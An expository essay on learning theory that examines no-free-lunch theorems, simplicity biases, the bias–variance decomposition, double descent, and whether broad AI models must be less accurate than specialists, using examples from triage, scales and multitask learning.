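Giving all tasks equal weight amounts to being certain that the labels have no pattern, though it may look like an admission of ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this point to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws do not affect what to expect from later ones.

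Even a very small doubt that coin tosses decide which kinds are tasty makes learning possible. A learner might give a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that all kinds are tasty, and the rest to fair coin tosses. A fair coin would make thirty kinds in a row tasty about once in a billion tries. So after thirty tasty kinds, the "all tasty" hypothesis is about a thousand times as probable as the coin-toss hypothesis, and the next kind is tasty with a probability above 99.9%.

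*Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (Baxter, 1999) instead attributes the result to Wolpert's measure of error, which leaves out the training inputs. The paper shows that, for a fixed test distribution, the theorem then requires that training and test inputs never overlap, as if someone trained a network on handwritten characters and tested it on faces. The mathematics is right, but the objection has little force. The uniform average makes learning impossible, and counting the training inputs hardly changes that average when there are very many possible inputs.

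Some no-free-lunch results don't use an average. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones and succeed if they eventually stop making mistakes. After the last mistake, the sequence matches the learner's predictions, so the finite stretch up to that point determines the rest. There are only as many finite stretches as whole numbers, but there are uncountably many endless sequences, so every learner succeeds on at most countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

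This is less alarming than it sounds, because the sequences that computer programs can generate are also only as numerous as the whole numbers. In principle a learner could succeed on all of them, but no learner that runs on a computer does. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that outputs a probability for the next item, there is a sequence in which the next item is always one to which the program gave at most 50%. A second program can generate this sequence by running the first, and the first never learns to predict it. So the existence claim holds even in a world where everything follows a computable rule.

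### Evidence that real tasks are not random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real tasks have short descriptions and that neural networks favour such tasks. Their experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old.

They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Let a classifier p give a probability to each of C possible labels, and let its penalty on an example be log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the right label. Guessing costs log₂ C bits per label. If n labels are random, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier satisfies

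average penalty ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a small constant. The proof relies on compression. Anyone can store a set of labels by storing a classifier together with the corrections to its predictions, and a good classifier needs few corrections. Random labels almost never compress, so no small classifier can be good on them. For example, a classifier with a million-bit description can save at most about 0.001 bits per label on a billion random yes-or-no labels. This applies even to labels the classifier was trained on, so the theorem limits what a model can store as well as what it can infer.

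Conversely, if a classifier saves many more bits than it takes to describe, the labels are almost certainly not random. The chance that random labels compress by 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Goldblum and colleagues ran this test with small networks on tables of data from many fields, and with image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. The total size of the corrections, the compressed network and the code needed to unpack it was well below the size of the raw labels for both image collections and for most of the tables.

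But two sets of labels can both be compressible and have nothing else in common. A better test of shared structure is to use a learner on data it was not designed for. Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, assume that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of a table about airline delays. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of such tables into an image, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the result. The networks still predicted well. To explain this, the paper uses a bound which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

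error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the trained model's compressed description in bits. If a model compresses to 1,000 bits and has 100,000 training examples, its error on new data is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error, with 99% probability. For the tables, the bound came close to the error that the networks actually made.

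So a bias designed for photographs was also useful for data on flight delays. This is evidence against the idea that every kind of data needs its own learner, but a bound on a network's error doesn't show that a learner designed for tables would do no better.

The group also tested language models. They listed short formulas made from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and integer division, and computed the sequence each one produces. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than a much smaller one.

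GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated ten-symbol sequences with untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, whose parameters were still random. Sequences that repeat a short block were already exponentially more common than irregular ones, and training strengthened the tendency. Repetition is a crude kind of simplicity, and emergency triage is far more complex than a sequence like 0, 1, 0, 1. Still, the result shows that a network's design can favour some patterns before any training.

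Wilson, who also worked on the 2024 paper, develops the idea further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He distinguishes restriction biases, which rule some solutions out, from soft biases, which only make them less preferred. A learner that fits only straight lines and gentle curves does badly when the truth is complicated, and one that fits any fifteenth-degree polynomial does badly when data are scarce. Wilson instead let a learner use all fifteen degrees but penalised the higher ones more. On three problems of differing complexity, this learner did at least as well as the other two at every amount of data.

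### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg doubts that such findings point to a universal preference for simplicity. The length of a description depends on the language, and a language could have a one-letter command for any rule, however arbitrary. Kolmogorov complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but for a given data set that constant can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, for any learner that outputs probabilities, there is a coding scheme that gives short codes to the outcomes to which the learner assigns high probability. In that sense every such learner is biased toward simplicity, and choosing a language amounts to choosing an inductive bias.

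The objection doesn't undermine the compression results, because a programming language that existed before the labels can't have the answers hidden in it. But it weakens the explanation that networks succeed because they approximate an ideal preference for short programs. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random parameters favour functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. He considers this interesting but only a starting point, because it is still unclear which data that particular bias suits.

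A short description doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. A short program containing a good cipher and its key can produce the cipher's output, but no practical learner can predict that output. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure because they do a limited amount of computation on each input.

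### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert published his defence in 2020, before this work, but it addresses an earlier argument of the same type by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. A learner's expected performance is

Σ P(f) × (the learner's performance on f),

summed over all tasks f, where P(f) is the probability of meeting task f. The designer controls how the learner performs on each task, and the world determines P. To do well, the learner has to be aligned with P, and knowing only that P isn't uniform doesn't reveal which learner that is.

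The oatmeal example shows why. Suppose the one-in-a-million hypothesis is instead "the first thirty kinds are tasty and all the others are bad". After thirty tasty kinds, the same arithmetic gives a probability above 99.9% that the next one is bad. This distribution departs from uniformity by the same amount as the original but favours the opposite learner. Wolpert therefore treats a preference for short programs as one more assumption about P, which needs its own defence.

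Wolpert goes further and proves that all algorithms also do equally well on average over all possible distributions P. He concludes that the uniform distribution is the average case rather than an exception. This adds little, because counting all distributions equally gives every task the same average probability, which is the old uniform average again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that critics can ask why all distributions should count equally. They think Wolpert must justify the uniform assumption before anyone else has to refute it. They also question what the probability of a task means. If it is a degree of belief, a uniform belief needs as much defence as any other, and if it is a physical chance, there is little reason to think that such a chance exists.

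Wolpert is right that non-uniformity alone isn't enough. But Goldblum and colleagues do more than reject uniformity, because they name a bias and compare it with real data. What they can't do is prove that the next data set will resemble those already collected. Wolpert illustrates this gap with two professors. Smith's search algorithms have usually beaten Jones's, but without an assumption about which universes are likely, nothing follows about next year. (He declines to discuss what this means for tenure decisions.)

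This is the philosophical problem of induction, and it affects narrow systems too. The maker of a triage tool assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, and the developer of a general-purpose model makes a similar assumption. A hospital that refused to make any such assumption would have to reject both the tool and the model.

### Assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that machine learning doesn't need a general assumption that the world is learnable. In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner is a procedure that receives only data. Many standard learners also take a class of candidate rules that the user chooses for the task, such as all decision trees of a certain depth.

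The usual procedure picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are H rules and n examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

√(ln H / 2n).

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for every task, even if none of the rules is exactly right, provided the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will later be used on. A learner that instead picks the rule with the most mistakes on the examples ends up equally close to the worst rule in the class. This is a mathematical reason to prefer the rule with the fewest mistakes, whatever the class.

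A similar result justifies cross-validation. If a developer trains 100 learners on half of 10,000 examples and keeps the one that does best on the other half, its expected error is within about 2 percentage points of the best learner's. Goldblum and colleagues consider 100 million candidate models and 20,000 test examples. They state that, with over 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data would exceed its test error by less than 3.4 points (their formula gives 2.4). Trying very many learners therefore adds little error, and a program could choose among them.

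These guarantees are consistent with the equal averages because they bound the learner's error only relative to the best rule in the class. When coin tosses determine the labels of a huge number of inputs, nearly every rule in the class is wrong about half the time, so the best rule is hardly better than the worst. The learner still does nearly as well as the best rule, but its predictions have no practical value.

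The user still has to defend the choice of class. A hospital might argue from medical knowledge that a few vital signs determine most urgency levels, so a shallow decision tree should do well. Doctors can dispute this claim about triage, and it is much easier to assess than a claim about all possible tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that such an argument rests on further assumptions, and that learner and class are hard to separate in deep learning. This is a limitation for general-purpose models, whose developers don't start from a short list of assumptions about medicine.

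### Shuffled functions in optimisation

The theorem Floridi cites is about search. When all the functions in a set are equally likely, it holds only if the set is closed under permutation. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that closure makes all searches equal on average because, even if the searcher knows how many untested inputs have each value, every arrangement of those values remains equally likely.

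Real problem sets rarely meet this condition. Suppose a baker is looking for the best oven temperature. If one possible oven burns more loaves as it gets hotter, closure would require another that burns none at 180 degrees, all of them at 181 and none at 182. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* proves that a set of functions isn't closed if every jump between neighbouring inputs must be smaller than the largest difference between two values of any one function in the set. Shuffling that function can put its highest and lowest values next to each other, which breaks the limit. The set also isn't closed if its functions must have fewer local minima, the dips where a search can get stuck, than the maximum possible.

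Igel and Toussaint also calculate that, with eight inputs and two possible values, only 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets of functions are closed under permutation. The argument from steepness is better than this count, because nobody draws problem sets at random. Their later work covers functions that are not equally likely. Equal performance then requires any two functions that are shuffles of each other to have the same probability, so the baker would have to consider the absurd oven exactly as likely as the ordinary one.

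*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that algorithms that may try the same input twice, as many practical ones do, also break the condition, so the theorem doesn't describe most real searches. But this only shows that some algorithms can perform better than others. The baker still has to know something about ovens to tell which ones are better.

### How many tasks can share one bias?

Both sides accept that every learner needs an inductive bias. Floridi's argument also requires the stronger claim that different tasks need different biases, so that a learner suited to many tasks can't be very good at each. Wilson describes this as conventional wisdom that people often draw from the no-free-lunch theorems. It doesn't follow from them, since a learner can be perfect on very many tasks that it can tell apart from its training data, with only a tiny increase in its average error on the others. For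 example, a thousand inputs have about 10³⁰¹ possible labelings. If a learner is perfect on a trillion of these, its average error on the rest must be above 1/2 by less than 10⁻²⁸⁹ for the overall average to be 1/2. Almost all of the remaining labelings are random noise that nobody wants to predict.

Whether the tasks people care about share a bias is an empirical question, and the history of the field suggests that many do. Engineers used to design separate features for images and text, later used a different type of network for each, and now use transformers for both. Wilson also cites a language model that was trained only to continue text but could forecast numerical series about as well as purpose-built models.

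Wilson's account of work on molecules comes closest to a direct comparison between a general learner and a specialist. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties, so a specialist can have this symmetry built in. A more flexible learner that merely favoured the symmetry often did as well, and it did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate. It needed a small amount of data to learn the symmetry that the specialist already had built in. A rare emergency with only a handful of recorded cases might not provide even that much data.

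## What does the bias–variance decomposition say about breadth?

The bias–variance decomposition splits a learner's expected squared error into three parts: noise in the data, the error of the learner's average prediction, and the variation in its predictions from one training set to the next. Textbooks usually describe a trade-off in which a more flexible learner is more accurate on average but its predictions vary more. A developer faces this kind of trade-off when deciding whether to build a symmetry of molecules into a learner or let it find the symmetry in data. If a general-purpose model were simply the product of a very flexible learner, the decomposition would seem to give a formula for the error that breadth adds.

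The "bias" in the name is *statistical bias*, the gap between a learner's average output and the right answer. It differs from inductive bias, though the appendix of *How to Shift Bias* shows how the two are related. A learner with the strongest possible inductive bias gives the same output whatever the data, so its variance is zero. Its statistical bias is as small as possible if the inductive bias is correct and as large as possible if it is wrong.

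### The identity

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought the decomposition from statistics into machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Suppose a learner has to predict a child's weight from the child's age x. Children of the same age differ in weight, so let y be the weight of a random child of age x and g the mean weight at that age. The learner produces a model from D, a random training set of some fixed size, and f is that model's prediction for age x. Let m be the average of f over all possible training sets of that size.

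Start with a single training set and average over children of age x:

E_y[(y − f)²] = E_y[(y − g)²] + (g − f)².

Expanding the square also produces the term 2(g − f) · E_y[y − g], which is zero because g is the mean of y. Now average over training sets. The first term on the right doesn't depend on D. The second splits in the same way as before, because f − m averages zero over training sets:

E_D[(g − f)²] = (g − m)² + E_D[(f − m)²].

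Putting the two steps together gives

expected squared error at x = E_y[(y − g)²] + (m − g)² + E_D[(f − m)²],

or noise, plus squared statistical bias, plus variance over retrainings. A further average over ages gives the expected error on the whole task.

For example, suppose the mean weight at some age is 12 kg, and half of all training sets lead to a prediction of 11 kg and the other half to 14 kg. The average prediction is 12.5 kg, so the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 2.25. They add up to 2.5, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 1 and 4.

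The variance here comes from retraining the learner on new data. A parent who consults one finished model sees only one value of f. Variation in that model's answers across repeated runs is a different quantity from this variance.

The identity holds for every learner and every task, but only for suitable measures of error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, explain that it extends to a family of penalties that includes the logarithmic one, with a different kind of average in place of m. It does not extend in this form to the error rate, which counts wrong answers, and there less variance can mean more errors. Suppose a patient is urgent, and 60% of training sets lead to a model that answers "not urgent". A learner that always gave the majority answer would have no variance over retrainings, but it would be wrong about this patient 100% of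 the time instead of 60%.

### A restricted estimator and an unrestricted one

A pharmacy's scale reads μ milligrams too high on average, where μ may be negative. To estimate μ, a technician puts a known weight on the scale n times and takes the mean of the errors. Each reading has a variance of 10, so the mean has a variance of 10/n. The technician then multiplies this mean by a number λ, where λ = 1 leaves it unchanged. Halving it, with λ = 0.5, makes sense if the technician believes most scales are nearly right.

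The average estimate is λμ, so the statistical bias is (λ − 1)μ, and

expected squared error = (1 − λ)²μ² + λ² · 10/n.

(There is no noise term, because the target is μ itself and not another noisy reading.) The results for two scales and two amounts of data are:

| Readings | Estimate | Error if μ = 1 | Error if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | half the mean | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | the mean | 1 | 1 |
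| 1,000 | half the mean | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | the mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With ten readings, halving the mean gives a better estimate for the scale that is nearly right and a worse one for the other. This is the closest the decomposition comes to a trade-off between certainty and scope. Like a specialist, the halved mean does better than the plain mean where its assumption is roughly true and worse elsewhere, while the plain mean is equally good on every scale.

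But the specialist's advantage depends on a shortage of data. Halving gives the smaller error whenever μ² is less than 30/n. With ten readings, this includes all scales that are off by less than 1.73 milligrams, but with a thousand readings it includes only those off by less than 0.17. With a thousand readings and μ = 1, the plain mean's error is about 25 times smaller than the specialist's. More readings let the technician use a method that works for a wider range of scales, just as more training examples let a learner use a richer set of candidate rules.

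A technician with many scales can sometimes have both advantages. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, discuss the James–Stein estimator, which sets λ from the data. With 100 scales and ten readings of each, it multiplies all the means by

λ = 1 − 98 / (the sum of the 100 squared means).

If the scales are far off, the sum is large and λ is close to 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, the adjustable estimator's total expected error is never higher than 100, the total for the plain means, and it is at most 2 if every scale is exact, as the specialist assumes. For an individual scale with an unusually large offset, the expected error can still be higher than with the plain mean.

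### When is the trade-off unavoidable?

The decomposition doesn't imply a trade-off between bias and variance, because their sum isn't fixed and a better learner or more data can reduce both. Geman and colleagues wrote only that there is "often a tradeoff", but still concluded from this that a machine versatile enough to approximate many different rules is necessarily sensitive to accidents of its training data and so needs a very large training set, whereas "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train".

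Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber looked for cases where no method whatsoever can escape. They count something as a trade-off only if a limit on one part forces the other above some level. One of their cases is a learner that has to recover an unknown curve from noisy measurements taken along it. Suppose the curve's slope is never steeper than L, and the learner estimates its height at one point by averaging the measurements within a distance h. In their model, where n stands for the amount of data, the variance of this average is 1/(2nh), so a wider window reduces it. But a wider window also brings in heights from further away, and the bias can reach Lh/2. Multiplying the two gives

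largest bias × variance = L/(4n),

whatever the value of h. The learner can move error from one part to the other but can't reduce the product.

Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber prove a limit of this kind for all methods, including neural networks with more parameters than training examples. If a method's worst-case bias is below 1, its worst-case bias times its worst-case variance is at least a constant divided by n. This holds only if the set of possible curves is wide enough. If all the curves stay close to zero, a method that always answers "zero" has modest bias and no variance, so the product is zero.

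The limit arises because the learner has almost no data at the exact point it is estimating and has to use data from nearby points. As a result, the error falls slowly. For curves with a limited slope, the best possible worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so a thousand times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100. If the slope also changes only gradually, the factor is about 250. For a single mean, such as the offset of one scale, it is 1,000. Weaker assumptions make a learner more flexible, but they also reduce how much it gains from each measurement.

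In other settings the trade-off is weaker or absent. Models with a fixed, small number of parameters typically don't have one in this strict sense. The technician can reduce variance by accepting some bias, but the plain mean has no bias and its variance still falls as 10/n. When a learner estimates thousands of quantities of which only a few differ from zero, the best methods can have a squared bias much larger than their variance, so they don't need to balance the two. A sequel, *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023), states that the trade-off "does not always hold" for such sparse quantities.

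Even where the trade-off is unavoidable, breadth here means the range of curves that one unknown curve might be. A learner that only does triage but assumes little about how urgency depends on blood pressure faces the same limit as any other learner.

### Statistical bias and the limits of a model class

Part of the intuition behind the trade-off is that statistical bias measures what a class of models is too simple to represent. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), for example, treats "bias" as another name for *approximation error*, which is how much worse the best model in the class is than the best possible prediction. Brown and Ali prove that the two differ. For squared error and the related penalties,

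squared statistical bias = approximation error + estimation bias,

where *estimation bias* is the error of the learner's average prediction minus the error of the best model in the class. This second term can be negative, because the average of several models from a class need not belong to the class.

Take three equally common inputs with the right answers 0, 5 and 10, and a learner whose models split the inputs at one place and give one answer on each side. The best such models answer 0, 7.5, 7.5 or 2.5, 2.5, 10. Both have a mean squared error of 4.17, which is therefore the approximation error. Suppose that half of all training sets lead to the first model and half to the second. The average prediction is 1.25, 5, 8.75, which has three different values, so no model in the class can produce it. Its mean squared error is only 1.04, so the squared bias is 1.04 and the estimation bias is −3.13.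 (The variance over retrainings is 3.13, which brings the total back to 4.17.)

Brown and Ali found the same effect in an experiment with decision trees of increasing depth. Beyond a depth of six, the statistical bias was zero, although even the best tree of that size still made errors. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low statistical bias that the model class is rich enough for the task. In the example, the developer can also avoid the supposed dilemma by deploying the average of many retrained models, which nearly eliminates the variance and reduces the error from 4.17 towards 1.04 without increasing the bias.

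### Double descent

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports that bias and variance could both fall as modern neural networks became wider. If flexibility always raised variance over retrainings, the largest networks should have been among the worst. Geman and colleagues' own experiments could have raised doubts about this earlier, an inconsistency the 2018 paper points out. On handwritten digits, variance dipped for their largest networks, which they attributed to unfinished training and their practice of stopping it early.

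Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described a pattern they called *double descent*. They trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits, using more and more randomly generated features. The error on new digits first fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. It peaked when there were as many features as training examples. At this point, called the *interpolation threshold*, the model first fit all its training data exactly, but it was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. A neural network with one hidden layer produced a similar curve on 4,000 digits, with a threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

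A case with one training example shows how this can happen. Suppose noise has shifted the example's label by 1, and the learner fits the label exactly by putting weights on the features. If the only feature has the value 0.01, the noise changes its weight by 100, and the prediction for an input where the feature is 1 also moves by 100. With 100 unrelated features whose values are about 1 or −1, many sets of weights fit the example, and the learner picks the set with the smallest weights. Each weight then changes by only about 0.01. These changes partly cancel on a new input, so the prediction moves by about 0.1, and the learner has far less variance than the first despite having 100 times as many parameters.

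The preference for small weights is an inductive bias, and with extra parameters there are more solutions to select from. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with curves through ten points. The weights of their 40-feature curve had a total size of about 695, adjusted for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the size was about 159 and the curve looked smoother. The explanation assumes that smooth solutions suit the task, as they seem to for digits.

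Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, dispute that such results go beyond the textbook curve. They re-examined the experiments that don't involve neural networks and found that the second descent began exactly where the method of adding parameters changed. With decision trees, Belkin's group had first grown a single tree to full size, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. As a single tree grows, the error either follows a U shape or falls steadily, and averaging more trees only lowers it. By switching to averaging earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it. In linear regression, they could also produce several peaks.

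They also replaced the number of parameters with an *effective* number. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number is the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs. For example, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest of 10,000 training examples has 10,000/5 = 2,000 effective parameters. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error on new inputs against this number, the curve with two descents became a single U, because extra trees and features had reduced the effective number.

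This settles less than it seems to, because the new axis is close to a measure of variance itself. If the weights are fixed, the variance of the prediction is exactly the sum of their squares times the noise variance. Both sides in effect agree that a model with many more parameters can have less variance, but they disagree about whether to call it more complex. Curth and colleagues also deliberately left out deep networks.

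More recent work supports a middle position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that double descent doesn't contradict the decomposition and comes largely from the variance term, which rises sharply near the threshold and can shrink again beyond it. It adds that larger models do not always generalise better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can describe the curve exactly for linear regression and a few similar methods, but there is still no complete theory. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) discusses label noise as one cause of a related effect, in which a single model's error falls, rises and falls again during training.

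Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, write that double descent appears across many designs and tasks, including language models, when a learner goes through a finite training set repeatedly. A model that sees most of its training text only once does not meet that condition. Vigl (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, found cases with limited data where models far beyond the threshold beat the best smaller ones. Vigl cautions that developers need to check in each domain whether this happens and whether the effect survives when they stop training early.

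An input with higher bias doesn't always have lower variance, either. In *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, Chen et al. measured both on individual examples, using groups of deep classification networks. On correctly classified examples, squared bias and variance were approximately equal, so examples with high squared bias tended to have high variance too.

### Flexibility is not scope

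These results all concern the flexibility of a model class, meaning how many different rules its models can represent. Flexibility does not determine how wide a model's scope is. A fifteenth-degree polynomial that predicts one patient's temperature from the time of day is very flexible but has a tiny scope. A fixed formula for converting units has no flexibility, but every laboratory in the world can use it.

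Scope alone doesn't determine the best amount of flexibility either. Geman and colleagues trained networks on 100 points to tell which side of a wavy line a point was on. When the line alone determined the answer, a network with 15 hidden units did best. When they randomly blurred the border, a network with one hidden unit did better. The two experiments had the same range of inputs and the same two possible answers, and differed only in the amount of noise.

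When a hospital has few recorded cases of an emergency, the decomposition is a reason to prefer a learner with strong, well-founded assumptions over a flexible one that starts from scratch. It isn't clear which kind of learner a general-purpose model is, because what it has learned from other material can act as an assumption about the emergency, which may help or hurt.

The decomposition applies to one task at a time, so it doesn't compare a model for one task with a model for many. A developer could pool triage, translation and tax questions into a single distribution, and the identity would still hold, but it would give only the average error for the mixture, not how three separate models would have done. To use the decomposition to argue that breadth reduces accuracy, someone would have to show that adding translation raises the squared bias or the variance on triage, which depends on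 whether the tasks compete for the model's capacity or help one another.

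## Does learning many tasks make a model worse at each one?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Their dispute rests on the claim that a system covering more tasks must do worse at each of them.

LeCun thinks people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. His example, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, is chess, where programs beat every human because the brain lacks the memory to search through enough lines of play. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data,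 and he thinks brains and large AI models come close. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests, because Hassabis is describing what a system could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun what it can do with limited ones. Neither says how much accuracy a model loses on one task when its developer adds another. The chess example doesn't help with that either, because Magnus Carlsen has devoted much of his life to chess and still loses to programs, so a lack of specialisation probably isn't the reason he loses.

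In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors turned his view into a recommendation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that developers should build specialists that learn new tasks quickly, and combine them where necessary. Its slogan is that one AI shouldn't fold both our proteins and our laundry. The paper replies to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

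### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, then reframe it in terms of energy. They argue that, given finite energy, an approach that spends it on a finite set of tasks will do better than one that spreads it over infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems, which place no limits on energy or memory. It gives much better support than they do to the claim that learning many tasks makes a model worse at each one, but it depends on conditions that don't follow from the theorems.

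Suppose a model needs 100 units of training to do triage well, with 80 spent on skills that other medical tasks also require, such as reading clinical notes, and 20 on triage itself. Ten specialists for ten such tasks would need 1,000 units. One model for all ten would need 80 + 200 = 280 and be just as good at triage as the specialist. If the developer has only 100 units, though, the shared skills leave 2 units for each task instead of 20, and the broad model does worse. If the tasks have nothing in common, the broad model needs the full 1,000.

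The argument therefore works when the budget stays fixed as tasks are added, the tasks have little in common, and the specialist would still benefit from more training. If accuracy on triage levels off after 100 units of training, a developer with 10,000 units has 9,900 left for other tasks. The comparison with infinitely many tasks makes the argument look stronger than it is, since nobody offers a model for that many.

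Goldfeder and colleagues more or less state these conditions themselves. They write of the capacity a system must devote to "additional unrelated tasks", and they grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. When learning them together makes performance worse, the effect is called *negative transfer*. Training changes each parameter of a network in whichever direction reduces the error. If a larger value would reduce errors on triage and a smaller one would reduce errors on translation, training on both produces a compromise that suits neither. A network with spare parameters has more ways to avoid the conflict.

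Two of their other arguments are weaker. The first is an analogy with biology, where a generalist organism has traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The analogy is weak because a developer can add parameters to a model, whereas an animal can't grow an extra organ for every habitat. The second argument is that planning problems can take impossibly long to solve in the worst case, and that a specialist avoids the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. Like Levesque and Brachman's trade-off, this means more computing time for the generalist but needn't produce wrong answers.

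Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a winning specialist is AlphaFold, whose designers tailored both its architecture and its training to proteins. AlphaFold shows what a specialist can achieve, but the methods it overtook were also built for proteins, so narrowness alone doesn't explain its lead. Goldfeder and colleagues didn't test any general-purpose model on proteins, though they consider it plausible that a model that handles both proteins and laundry would fall short of the specialist, "unless it internally recovers specialization".

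This exception is large, because many language models already use *routing*, in which a small component called a router picks one or a few of many sub-networks to process each token. The developer can add sub-networks without adding much computation per token. Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an acknowledgement that sharing every parameter among all tasks doesn't work well, and they may be right. But a hospital that buys a routed model gets one product with a very wide scope, and the claim is that wider scope reduces accuracy. If such a model matches the specialist because its parts have specialised, its breadth requires more memory from the developer but doesn't reduce the accuracy the hospital gets.

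### What a learner has to know about its tasks

If some tasks help each other and others interfere, a learner with data from many tasks must work out which data to use. There are no-free-lunch theorems about this problem. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) consider a learner that has some data from a target task and datasets from many other tasks, all with two possible labels. They assume that the same rule is best for every task, which seems to be the ideal case for learning them together. The tasks differ only in how often each kind of input appears and how noisy the labels are.

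They measure a model by its *excess error*, which is its error rate minus that of the best rule available to the learner. With n examples from the target task alone, a learner can reach an excess error of the order of

n^(−1/(2−β)),

where β is between 0 and 1 and describes the noise. If the labels are always clearly more reliable than a coin toss, β is 1 and the excess error falls as 1/n. With no such restriction β is 0, and it falls only as 1/√n.

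Data from another task are worth less, or occasionally more. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their value with a *transfer exponent* ρ, defined by the condition that for every rule the learner might choose

excess error on the target ≤ C × (excess error on the other task)^(1/ρ),

where C is a constant. Then n examples from the other task are worth about n^(1/ρ) examples from the target. With ρ = 2, for instance, 10,000 records from a clinic are worth about 100 of the hospital's own. The exponent can differ in the two directions. A clinic that sees many borderline patients has records that are useful to a hospital that sees few, but the hospital's records may be of little use to the clinic.

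The simplest way to learn from several tasks is to pool all the data, but pooling can make a model much worse at one of them. Suppose every child with a certain rash needs urgent care. A hospital has 100 records of the rash, all correctly labeled, and a clinic has 80,000, labeled almost at random. About 36% of the time, the clinic's wrong labels will outnumber its right ones by more than 100, and a learner that follows the majority of all 80,100 records will classify the rash as not urgent. It would have learned the right answer from the hospital's records alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a more general result, in which pooling raises the excess error on the target task to at least 25 percentage points while the model still does well on the other task.

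In this example the learner could have ignored the clinic. With only one extra dataset, some method always gets close to the best possible result without being told how the tasks are related. The difficulty arises with very many datasets. Suppose a million clinics each send five labels for the rash, and the hospital has no records of its own. At a hundred of the clinics the labels are always right, and at the rest they are practically coin tosses. A learner that knows which hundred to trust has 500 correct labels. Without that knowledge, it can look for clinics whose five labels agree, but about 62,500 of the unreliable clinics will send five identical labels by chance. Roughly half of these will be right and half wrong, with a typical difference of about 250 clinics between the two groups, which is more than the hundred reliable ones. Even the best method that isn't told which clinics to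 trust will get the answer wrong about a third of the time.

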